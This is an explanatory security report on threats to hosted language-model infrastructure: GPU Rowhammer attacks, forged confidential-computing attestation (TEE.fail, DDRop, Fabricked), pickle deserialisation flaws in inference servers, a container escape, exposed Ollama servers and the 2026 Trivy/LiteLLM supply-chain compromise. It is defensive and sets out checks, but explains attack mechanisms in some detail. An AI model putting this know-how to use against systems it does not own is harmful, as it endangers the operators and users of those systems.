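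In the GPUThor paper, the researchers gained root access to the host with ECC on, by two routes, although some press reports say the attack only crashed the card. The first route used the silent triple flip and worked even with the IOMMU on. The second used double flips. After the card detects one, the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, and they can use the corrupted page table until then. The attacker needs less than one millisecond to overwrite the host's record of the program's privileges. This route works only with the IOMMU off, and 26 of the 94 detected errors were suitable for it. Finding and mapping the usable flips took four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

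Some coverage overstates the findings. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers showed this on only one card and assumed that the attacker had sole use of it. The article also reports 387 double flips and two triple flips with ECC on, but those totals come from the tests with ECC off.

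The result with both ECC and the IOMMU on depends on a single triple flip, so it's hard to say how often an attacker would succeed. However, the researchers searched only about 1% of the card's banks, and a patient attacker who searched many more would probably find other triple flips.

### Which cards are at risk

Rowhammer on a GPU requires the attacker to run code on that GPU already. Sending questions to the insurer's assistant would not be enough.

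The demonstrated flips are also limited to certain cards. Lin and colleagues' patterns produced no flips on a laptop RTX 3080, an A10, several cards from the newer Ada generation, or an A30, which uses the stacked memory (HBM) found in data-centre accelerators. These cards aren't necessarily immune, because they may have a different form of Target Row Refresh that a new pattern could defeat. The researchers list no tests of cards with the newer memory types GDDR7 or HBM3.

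Large models usually run on data-centre accelerators such as the A100 and H100, and *GPU Memory Exploits* says that neither of the attacks it describes works on those. Their memory chips have built-in error correction, which probably hides single flips. The GPUThor paper argues that a triple flip on an A100 would still let an attacker take control, because the A100's error correction has the same limits. But nobody has publicly produced such a flip on an A100, so this is a prediction about what one would allow. The insurer should therefore worry more about running a small model on a rented A6000 than a large one on H100s.

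### Comparing the defences

On 21 August 2026, Nvidia issued new advice that, according to The Next Web, tells customers to turn on ECC and the IOMMU together, monitor error reports and restrict untrusted workloads. ECC is still worth having because it stops the four earlier attacks and makes GPUThor much slower. But customers can't always follow the advice. One provider withheld the ECC setting from the GPUThor researchers, and *GPUBreach* mentions two other cloud companies that rent out affected cards with ECC off by default.

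Giving each customer a separate card is the strongest protection against other customers because it keeps their code off the GPU, but it costs more. Separate containers on one card don't provide the same protection, since they still share its memory. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card into partitions, but the GPUBreach researchers say they don't know how this affects their attack. Even a dedicated card doesn't protect the insurer from malicious code in its own software. A package like the fake "torchtriton" could start with an ordinary user's permissions and use the GPU to gain root access.

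The IOMMU protects the host's main memory but not other users' data on the card. That protection also depends on the driver. Both attacks that got past the IOMMU worked because the driver failed to check what the card sent. Nvidia could add those checks and store page tables well away from user data. These software changes would make it much harder to use a flip to take control of the machine. The Next Web reports that no patch is possible without new hardware, which may be true of preventing the flips themselves.

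Error reports can reveal an attack while the attacker is still looking for usable flips. With ECC on, a sudden rise in corrected errors is a strong warning. However, the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a silent triple flip looks like another corrected error. Monitoring is therefore most useful if it leads someone to remove the suspicious program quickly.

Re-hashing the loaded weights is a more direct check on the model. The operator records a hash of the weights once they are in the GPU's memory and recalculates it at intervals. This would catch a GPUHammer-style flip at the next check, but the model might give wrong answers until then. It would not catch stolen data, a changed page table or the altered cuBLAS instruction, because none of those changes the weights. An attacker who can write anywhere in the GPU's memory could also interfere with a hash calculation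 on the same card, so the operator should copy the weights back to the host and hash them there. Regularly asking the model questions with known answers would catch some of what hashing misses, since an accuracy drop as large as the one in the cuBLAS experiment would show up within a few questions.

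## TEE.fail and forged proofs of a protected GPU

Hashing the weights on the host only helps if the insurer can trust the host, and on a rented server the host belongs to the cloud company. The company's administrators control the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines, so they can normally read a customer's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the customer's work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it.

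A customer can't tell remotely whether the protection is on, so the hardware has to supply proof. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server forge that proof.

### A protected virtual machine and a protected GPU

Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program. AI services mostly use confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole operating system and everything running on it, so customers don't need to rewrite their software. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, which the hypervisor never receives, and decrypts the data only inside the chip.

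A language model does most of its work on the GPU, outside this protection. Nvidia therefore added a protected mode to its GPUs, starting with the H100. It publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the design by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100. A prompt reaches the GPU as follows:

1. The confidential virtual machine encrypts the prompt with a key that it shares only with the GPU.
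2. It puts the encrypted prompt in ordinary memory, where the host can copy it but can't read it.
3. The GPU fetches the prompt, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.
4. The answer goes back the same way under a different key.

A firewall in the GPU stops the host from reading the protected region and most of the chip's control settings. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million positions in the control space and found 1,042 that still returned a value when protection was on. Nvidia has not explained what most of them do. The researchers also found that the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU but leaves some accompanying data readable. A malicious host could use this data to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers reported both problems to Nvidia.

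### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose the insurer has fine-tuned a model on its own claims records. It sends the weights to the rented machine in encrypted form and holds back the key until the machine has proved that it is protected. A program called a verifier checks the proof:

1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The machine's evidence has to include this number, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
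2. **Measurement.** The hardware hashes the firmware, software and settings that the machine started with. The GPU's report contains 64 such measurements.
3. **Signature.** The CPU signs its evidence with an attestation key. The GPU signs its own report with a key derived from a secret that Nvidia put in the chip during manufacture.
4. **Certificate chain.** The verifier checks that one certificate vouches for the signing key, that another vouches for the first, and so on up to the manufacturer. Nvidia's chain has five certificates. The verifier keeps its own copy of the top one, because a compromised driver could supply a fake, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the others.
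5. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurements with expected values. Nvidia publishes signed lists for its drivers and firmware, but the insurer has to work out the values for its own software.
6. **Release.** If everything matches, the insurer sends the key to the weights and lets its staff start sending prompts.

The program that checks the GPU often runs inside the confidential virtual machine. The insurer can rely on its result only if the CPU's evidence shows that the virtual machine is running the right program.

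The comparison in step 5 is also less informative than it sounds. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, Google signs the expected measurements of the firmware in its confidential virtual machines but doesn't publish the source code or offer a reproducible build. A match shows that the machine started the firmware Google intended, but the customer has to trust Google about what that firmware does. On Microsoft's Azure, according to the same post, Intel's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software that runs beneath the customer's operating system.

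### Reading secrets from encrypted memory

All six steps depend on the attestation key staying secret. Intel's processors keep it in encrypted memory, and a server's memory sits on removable modules outside the processor. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues put an interposer, a small circuit board, between one module and its socket and recorded the encrypted data as it passed. They built the interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, and about 15 minutes according to the Ritual engineer's post.

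The recordings are useful because the encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext C depends only on the key K, the address a and the data P:

C = E(K, a, P)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the wires twice. Suppose the insurer's system keeps its latest claim decision at address A. With made-up ciphertexts, an attacker might record this:

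| Time | Address | Data (hidden) | Ciphertext (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | approve | 7F3C |
| 9:05 | A | refuse | B219 |
| 9:10 | A | approve | 7F3C |
| 9:15 | A | approve | 7F3C |
| 9:20 | B | approve | 40DE |

Without breaking the cipher, an attacker who submitted the 9:00 claim and knows that the insurer approved it can tell that the insurer also approved the claims at 9:10 and 9:15. If there are only two possible decisions, the insurer must have refused the 9:05 claim. In the last row, the same word is encrypted differently at a different address, so the attacker has to build a separate dictionary for each address.

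A counter that changed with every write would prevent this, because the three approvals at address A would produce three different ciphertexts. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers protected memory more strongly, but covered only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that protection on servers so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte.

Cryptographic keys leak in a similar way. A program that signs a message may read stored values in an order that depends on its secret key, and an observer who recognises repeated ciphertexts can work out parts of the key. Chuang and colleagues used this to recover the key at the base of Intel's attestation system from a single signing operation. The machine was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust rating, "UpToDate".

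With that key, an attacker can write a false report that contains the verifier's fresh challenge and all the expected measurements, then sign it. The certificates are genuine, so the report passes every check. According to the Ritual engineer's post, the researchers produced a report with nonsensical measurements that Intel's verification software rated "UpToDate". The attacker can create such reports on any computer, even one without a TEE.

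The AMD result was narrower. AMD's newest server processors, the Zen 5 generation, have a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext, but an interposer can still read it from the wires. Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. That exposes a customer's secrets, but not the key AMD's processors use to sign attestation reports.

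Two attacks on older DDR4 memory came a few weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap, like TEE.fail, recorded memory traffic, and its developers obtained an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes. Battering RAM not only recorded the traffic but interfered with it. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that the researchers captured the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting, so AMD's security processor attested that the malicious machine was legitimate. Keysight added that neither attack directly affected DDR5 memory or Intel's TDX. TEE.fail, which works on both, became public six days after Keysight published this.

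### A genuine report from the wrong GPU

The researchers defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation by using a genuine report from a GPU in another computer, so they did not need to steal a key from Nvidia.

Suppose a dishonest operator has two machines. Machine A contains an H100 in protected mode. Machine B, which will run the insurer's model, has its protection switched off. The insurer sends its challenge to machine B, the operator forwards it to machine A, and the H100 there signs a report. The challenge is fresh, the signature and certificates are valid, and the measurements match. But the report doesn't identify the virtual machine that will receive the insurer's data, so the operator can present the report as machine B's.

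The CPU's attestation would normally expose this trick by showing that machine B wasn't running the approved software, which would have checked its own GPU and refused to start. TEE.fail lets the operator forge that attestation too. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software under TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

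One response is to tie the two reports together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's report inside the CPU's report before the CPU signs it. This stops an operator from pairing reports from different machines, but someone with a stolen Intel key could still put a borrowed GPU report inside a forged CPU report. Nvidia could also make the GPU sign the identity of the virtual machine it is connected to. But an attacker could still connect a protected GPU to an unprotected virtual machine and read the prompts there before they reach the GPU.

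*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that attestation establishes the properties of a protected environment, but the customer must also confirm that this environment is the one receiving the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attack in which the customer checks a genuine server but encrypts the data to a compromised one. The affected services include the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

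### When the owner is the suspect

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks such as TEE.fail are outside the scope of the protection they promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that a processor update can't change how the encryption works, so servers already in use will remain vulnerable.

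For a large cloud company, this is a reasonable position. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An employee would have to get an interposer past all of them, install it on a live server and leave unnoticed. Confidential computing still protects the insurer against more likely threats, such as a curious administrator or malware on the host.

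Physical security offers little protection when the suspect owns the machine, because the owner decides who can enter the building. Some blockchain networks let anyone add a server that presents a valid attestation, even one in the owner's basement. Chuang and colleagues attacked the software of one such network, Secret, which is meant to keep its users' contracts private. All the servers that validate Secret's transactions share one master key, so a single dishonest owner could expose every contract. They also attacked BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, and showed that an operator could see pending transactions and trade ahead of them.

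AI companies face the same problem in more ordinary settings. The insurer might rent GPUs from a small provider whose premises it has never seen. A developer might install its secret weights on a customer's own server and rely on the TEE to stop the customer from copying them. In both cases, the TEE is meant to guard against whoever has physical access to the hardware.

Buyers could easily miss this exclusion. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model for protected GPUs in which the attacker may have physical access to the host and its memory, and exclude only sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, go further in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Eight months after TEE.fail, they wrote that confidential computing protects prompts and weights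 from someone with physical access, among others.

### Fixes and new attacks in 2026

Nobody has fixed TEE.fail in existing processors, and a cheaper physical attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that drops some of the processor's writes to DDR5 memory. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the device costs under $200 and that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD. Both companies again said that the attack was outside their threat models.

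Three other attacks disclosed in 2026 need no physical access, which makes them more worrying for customers of a well-guarded data centre. All three target AMD's SEV-SNP:

| Attack | Disclosed | Access needed | Forged attestation shown on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the host's software | Intel SGX and TDX |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the host's software | Not reported |
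| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Physical, plus control of the host's software | Intel TDX |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP |

StackWarp lets the host interfere with a program running inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that researchers could recover a private key from one faulty signature.

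Fabricked works while the server is starting up. AMD's security processor keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Malicious start-up firmware changes how the chip routes data, so the entries never reach the table. SEV-SNP still reports that it has started successfully, and the host can then read and change customers' memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes the attack as succeeding every time. Mior achieves much the same result by redirecting the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, according to XCA's *Mior* (2026).

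AMD accepts that SEV-SNP should withstand a malicious host, and it released updates for StackWarp and Fabricked. A verifier can therefore refuse any machine whose attested firmware version lacks the fixes. Checking the version doesn't protect against TEE.fail, because that attack extracted the key from a fully updated machine.

### What Blackwell changes and what protection costs

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, close two gaps in GPU protection. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. A protected model that needs several H100s therefore has to send data between them through the host. They write that Blackwell's B100 encrypts both its memory and NVLink, but they couldn't test it because no cloud company offered the B100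 in protected mode.

The NVLink change probably matters more in practice. A GPU's memory is inside the same package as the chip, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach it, probably destroying the GPU. Many large models, however, need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink. Neither change prevents TEE.fail, because that attack takes its key from the CPU's memory.

Studies on the two generations measured how much throughput (text generated or training done per second) customers lose by turning protection on:

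| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---:|
| One H100 running a small Llama 2 model | 4–8% |
| B200s serving a model, well configured | 1–3% |
| B200s serving a model with standard software | 30–40% |
| Eight B200s training a model | 10–13% |

The H100 figures come from Chrapek and colleagues and the rest from Asad and Grunseid. The B200 is another Blackwell chip. The two studies ran different models, so the table doesn't show that Blackwell's protection has less overhead than the H100's.

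The large gap between the two B200 serving results comes mostly from the way software sends work to the GPU. Starting one piece of work takes 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the command has to travel over an encrypted channel. In one test, vLLM started about 185 pieces of work for each step of text generation. The added delay per step was therefore about

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) µs ≈ 2.3 ms.

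A step that took 4.5 milliseconds without protection took 6.8 with it, so the server produced a third less text. Software that groups many pieces of work into one command avoids most of this delay. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data over NVLink, and encryption reduces that link's capacity by 10% to 18%.

Asad and Grunseid did not test the system's security. Chrapek and colleagues had expected encrypted memory to slow Blackwell noticeably, but the B200's calculations ran about as fast with protection on as with it off. The encryption may be efficient, but they did not check whether the chip was encrypting its memory.

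### What an attestation still proves

A genuine attestation shows that real Intel or AMD chips and real Nvidia chips started the software with the listed hashes in protected mode. Like a signature, it doesn't show that the software or the model is harmless. The insurer also needs a reason to believe the attestation is genuine, which depends on who has had physical access to the hardware.

The insurer has to trust more than the machine it rents, because a verifier with default settings accepts evidence from any up-to-date Intel processor. An attacker who steals the key from one processor can use it to sign false evidence about any other machine. Suppose each processor has an independent one-in-a-million chance of having leaked its key. The probability that at least one has leaked is 63% if the verifier accepts a million processors, and 0.01% if it accepts only 100 named ones.

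Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest accepting only processors that the customer knows to be in secure places. Several projects are trying to make that knowledge checkable:

- Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, combine the processor's attestation with evidence from a separate security chip that the cloud company vouches for. A report relayed from a machine elsewhere would then fail the check.
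- Intel has designed a certificate with which an operator can sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The Ritual engineer's post says that Intel had not yet released the tools and that AMD had announced nothing similar.
- An industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a processor is where its operator claims. This doesn't require the operator's signature, but someone has to check each processor.

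Microsoft signs evidence that a virtual machine is running in Azure, but Google did not do this for its ordinary confidential virtual machines when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* was published. The post also notes that every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run its servers or began doing so.

These measures make the customer rely on whoever controls the building, which is partly what confidential computing was supposed to avoid. But with a TEE and a list of approved processors, the insurer mainly has to trust the cloud company to guard its servers and install security updates, instead of trusting every administrator who can log in to the host. That is a good trade with a large cloud company. A developer whose weights run in a customer's own building, however, gains little from the customer's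 signed promise that nobody has touched the machine. The developer would need to put the server in a data centre that the customer doesn't control.

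## Security flaws in the software that serves models

A genuine attestation shows which inference server a rented machine started, but that server may have security flaws. In November 2025 the security company Oligo described the same mistake it had found in six inference servers, including vLLM.

### How unpacking a message can run code

Large models often run on several GPUs or machines at once, and the programs on them constantly exchange messages. A program keeps its data in memory as objects. To send an object, the program turns it into a string of bytes (serialisation), and the receiver rebuilds the object from those bytes (deserialisation).

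A format such as JSON stores only data, such as text, numbers and lists. Python's pickle format can handle almost any object because it stores instructions for rebuilding it. To rebuild a date, the instructions might name Python's date function and supply the values 2026, 3 and 12. The receiving program looks up the function and calls it. An attacker can write a message that names a different function, such as one that runs operating-system commands, and the program will call that. Inspecting the rebuilt object offers no protection, because the command has already run. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, advises projects to avoid pickle. Some model files also use pickle and carry the same risk.

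Pickle does little harm if only trusted programs can connect to the server. But the six inference servers used it with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, on network connections without authentication. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. An attacker who gets a message to that function can run code with the server's permissions, which usually include access to the weights, the users' prompts and any keys on the machine.

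### One mistake in six projects

Oligo Security noticed the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then searched other projects for it. The table combines the findings in Oligo's *ShadowMQ* with the public advisories. Each CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of known flaws.

| Project | Identifier | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
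| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unfixed and made a new one the default |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added message authentication (version 0.18.2) |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format (version 25.6) |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

The Meta and Microsoft entries are based on Oligo's account. Advisories confirm the flaws in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max, but describe them as harder to exploit than Oligo's summary suggests. The Modular flaw affects only servers where the operator has switched on one experimental feature, according to OSV's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability* (2025). Nvidia's description of the TensorRT-LLM flaw, reproduced by GCVE (2025), involves an attacker with local access to the server.

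Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but the maintainers wrote in NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* that they had "decided not to fix this issue". They explained that the flaw affects only the old engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and that repairing it would be invasive. They told anyone still using that engine across several machines to keep it on a secure network. OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026) lists every version from 0.5.2 up to but not including 0.10.0 as affected.

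The vLLM flaw also affects the secondary machines, which connect to a primary one and unpickle the data it sends. An attacker would first have to take over the primary machine or redirect traffic on the local network. The flaw is therefore most likely to help an intruder who already controls one machine spread to the others.

Oligo demonstrated working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max, but did not report anyone else using these flaws. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet. Only some clearly belonged to inference servers, and Oligo does not say how many. The company sells a product for detecting attacks like the ones it demonstrated.

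### Why one patch did not protect the others

SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo traces Modular Max's code to both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence of copying is weaker for TensorRT-LLM, for which Oligo points to nearly identical patterns. Nvidia's programmers could have made the same mistake independently by using ZeroMQ's convenience function.

Copied code is harder to track than a shared package. If SGLang had imported vLLM's messaging code as a package, a software bill of materials would have listed it and an update could have fixed it. A copied file usually has no separate entry in that list. If the insurer runs SGLang and receives a warning about CVE-2025-30165, an employee may mark it as irrelevant because the inventory doesn't include vLLM, even though SGLang contains the same flaw. A scanner that matches package names and versions would also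 miss it.

The same mistake then appeared in other parts of SGLang's own code. In March 2026, CERT/CC described two flaws that let an attacker run code by sending network messages, one in image and video generation and one in a system that splits work between machines. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. Two months later, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported another pickle flaw, in a scheduler that accepts connections on every network interface by default. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported the same problem in a backup feature. When each of these two later notes came out, the maintainers had neither answered CERT/CC nor released a patch. They had begun moving to msgpack by July, but pickle was still the default.

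Nvidia's experience shows the difficulty of making pickle safe without removing it. Its first fix used a message authentication code, or HMAC. The sender and receiver share a secret key K, and the sender attaches a tag t to each message m:

t = HMAC(K, m)

Before unpickling a message, the receiver recalculates its tag and discards the message if the two tags differ. This stops anyone who doesn't have the key, but an intruder on a machine that has it can still produce valid tags for malicious messages.

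Nvidia disclosed two more deserialisation flaws in TensorRT-LLM in May 2026. For one, it introduced a restricted unpickler, which only calls functions on an approved list. Corgea's *CVE-2025-33255, CVE-2026-24142* explains that the first list included everything in PyTorch's modules, and that Nvidia later narrowed it to the few types the program needed. In July Nvidia disclosed a flaw in the restricted unpickler that TensorRT-LLM uses to load weights, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24233* (2026). On the same day it disclosed unsafe handling of ZeroMQ messages in the program's visual generation server, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24220* (2026) records. Meta and Modular chose a more reliable repair by using a data-only format, in which a message can't name a function to call.

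### An escape from the container

Operators often run an inference server in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs. All containers on a machine share the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. The kernel gives each container its own view of files, processes and network connections. This separation is supposed to prevent a program in one container from reading or changing the host or the other containers, even if an attacker fully controls the program.

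A container that uses a GPU needs some of the host's driver files and access to the device. Nvidia's Container Toolkit supplies these as the container starts, using helper programs that run on the host with root access. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed that one helper accepted settings from the container's image, the package of files used to start it. A malicious image could use these settings to make the helper load a file from inside the container and run its code as root on the host.

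CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, could have let one customer on a shared GPU server reach the other customers' prompts, data and weights. The attack did not involve Rowhammer or any other hardware fault. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. The attacker had to be able to start a container from an image of their choice, which cloud companies that rent out GPUs often allow customers to do. An intruder who had only taken over a running inference server would also have needed a way to start a new container.

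### Counting servers that answer anyone

Many operators make a simpler mistake and leave the server open to the internet. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues looked for exposed copies of Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine. It has no built-in authentication, so an operator who opens it to the network has to put another server in front of it to check who is connecting.

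The researchers used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, from September to mid-December 2025. Nearly 230,000 of the servers they examined hosted Ollama at some point. They confirmed just over 113,000 of these by checking that the server answered basic status queries as Ollama would. Most ran old versions, and the software was generally about as old as the installation, so their owners had probably never updated it.

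The count covers servers that answered, so it doesn't show how many companies were at risk, who owned the servers, whether they held private data or whether anyone had misused them. Some may have been hobbyists' machines or decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. The count also omits other inference servers, such as vLLM, and any server that Shodan did not find. The American share may be high partly because foreign customers rent American machines.

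Even so, some criminals resell access to open servers. Girnus and colleagues report that many exposed servers let an outsider replace the model or change its standing instructions. They also found 2,500 exposed copies of Chroma, a database that often stores the documents an AI system searches. An AI model classified a sample of these documents and found apparent personal and company data, but nobody checked its classifications by hand.

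The same report counts 2,130 AI-related vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. The researchers searched the CVE catalogue for keywords and had a language model check the matches. Their definition is broad, and about half of the vulnerabilities they counted from 2018 to 2025 were in GPUs and related software, including ordinary Nvidia drivers. The totals also depend on how hard people look for flaws. The count rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, largely because Google had audited its TensorFlow framework. The 2025 figure is therefore a poor measure of the danger to any one inference server.

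### The checks and their order

The insurer should start with an inventory, because it can't protect a server it doesn't know about. The inventory has to cover the contents of container images, because TensorRT-LLM, according to Corgea, is often built into an image without appearing in the application's own list of packages. Automated tools can miss AI servers or misread their versions. *Securing the AI Agent* gives the example of llama.cpp, which numbers its builds like "b7824", so tools that expect ordinary version numbers fail. If nobody can say whether a new advisory affects the company, or the cloud bill includes a GPU that nobody recognises, the inventory is incomplete.

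Closing public access comes next, because it is quick and gives some protection even against flaws that nobody has patched. Only the machines that serve the model should reach its internal ports, and only the gateway should reach the port that answers requests. A connection from an unfamiliar address is a sign that this has failed, and may be the only sign if the intruder just listens. GitLab's *CVE-2025-30202* (2025) describes a vLLM port that sent internal data to anyone who connected.

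The server should require authentication, even on a private network. An API key protects the port that receives user requests, but may not protect the internal connections between machines. NixOS's *vLLM*, a security notice from a Linux project, reports that attackers could also bypass the API-key check itself in every version of vLLM from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. Sending a test request without a key reveals missing authentication but may not reveal a bypass like this one, so the operator should also watch for heavy GPU use with no matching requests in the application's logs.

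Patch deadlines should depend on who can reach the flaw, because severity scores often disagree. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two scores for the Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. The US vulnerability database scored both TensorRT-LLM flaws of May 2026 at 9.8, based on an attacker on the network, while Nvidia scored them at 7.5 and 6.3, based on an attacker with local access. The insurer might allow two days for a flaw that strangers can reach and two weeks for one behind several barriers. If no patch exists by the deadline, the insurer should switch off the affected feature or isolate the server.

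A patch may also leave the cause in place. In January 2026, OSV's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026) reported that an earlier vLLM fix had only turned off a vulnerable feature by default, so operators who turned it on could still suffer denial-of-service attacks. Operators can spot missed patching deadlines by looking for old version numbers in the inventory. If an unpatched inference server is attacked, it may start programs it has never started before, a sign that SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-60455* tells operators to watch for.

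Isolation limits the damage when the earlier checks fail. A provider that lets customers run their own containers should give each customer a separate virtual machine or, for the strongest protection, a separate physical server. The insurer can ask which of these it is paying for. Signs of failed isolation might include a customer's container contacting another customer's machines, or a process on the host that no administrator started. An intruder with root access can erase the host's logs, so the operator should copy each log entry to another machine as it is written.

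The last step is a scan from outside the company's network, because a configuration file shows only what somebody intended. The scanner should try every public address the company owns and look specifically for AI servers, which many general scanners can't recognise. It should find only the services the company meant to publish, and those should refuse requests without a key. The insurer should repeat the scan after every network change, because one new firewall rule can expose a server that passed the day before. An outside scan can't rule out flaws like vLLM's, which only somebody already inside the network can reach.

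## The LiteLLM and TanStack package attacks of 2026

Closing ports and requiring passwords do not stop malicious code that arrives in a routine update. In 2026, attackers repeatedly got such code into widely used packages by breaking into the projects' build pipelines. These automated systems, often called CI/CD, test, build and publish a project's software, and they often hold powerful credentials.

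The insurer could have been exposed to the first of these attacks if its gateway was LiteLLM, a widely used open-source project. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attackers got to LiteLLM through Trivy, a free program from the company Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically every time they build something. The chain took about a month:

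- Late February: an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's pipeline and copied a privileged access token, according to the blogger Robert.
- 1 March: the Trivy team disclosed the theft and began replacing its credentials.
- 19 March: the attacker, who still had access, published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. The attacker also altered the add-ons that run Trivy on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code and run their pipelines.
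- 23 March: the same group tampered with KICS, a scanner from the company Checkmarx.
- 24 March: attackers used LiteLLM's stolen publishing token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

Security firms attribute the campaign to a group called TeamPCP.

The Trivy team replaced its credentials after the first theft, but Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that the process took a few days and that the team did not revoke all the old credentials at once. Mondoo presents it as a possibility, not an established fact, that the attacker used an old token that still worked to read new credentials from the pipeline's stored secrets. Revoking that token later would then have done little to remove the attacker's access. Aqua Security (2026) confirms that its early containment was incomplete and that the attacker reused the access. It is safer to revoke every old credential before creating new ones, even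 though this stops releases for a while.

On 19 March, projects that used Trivy began running malicious code without changing anything themselves. A pipeline usually refers to an add-on by a tag, a label such as "v1" that points to one version of the code. Anyone with enough rights over the add-on's repository (where a project keeps its code) can move the tag to different code. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of one Trivy add-on and replaced all seven tags of another. Pipelines that used those tags then received a program that stole their credentials.

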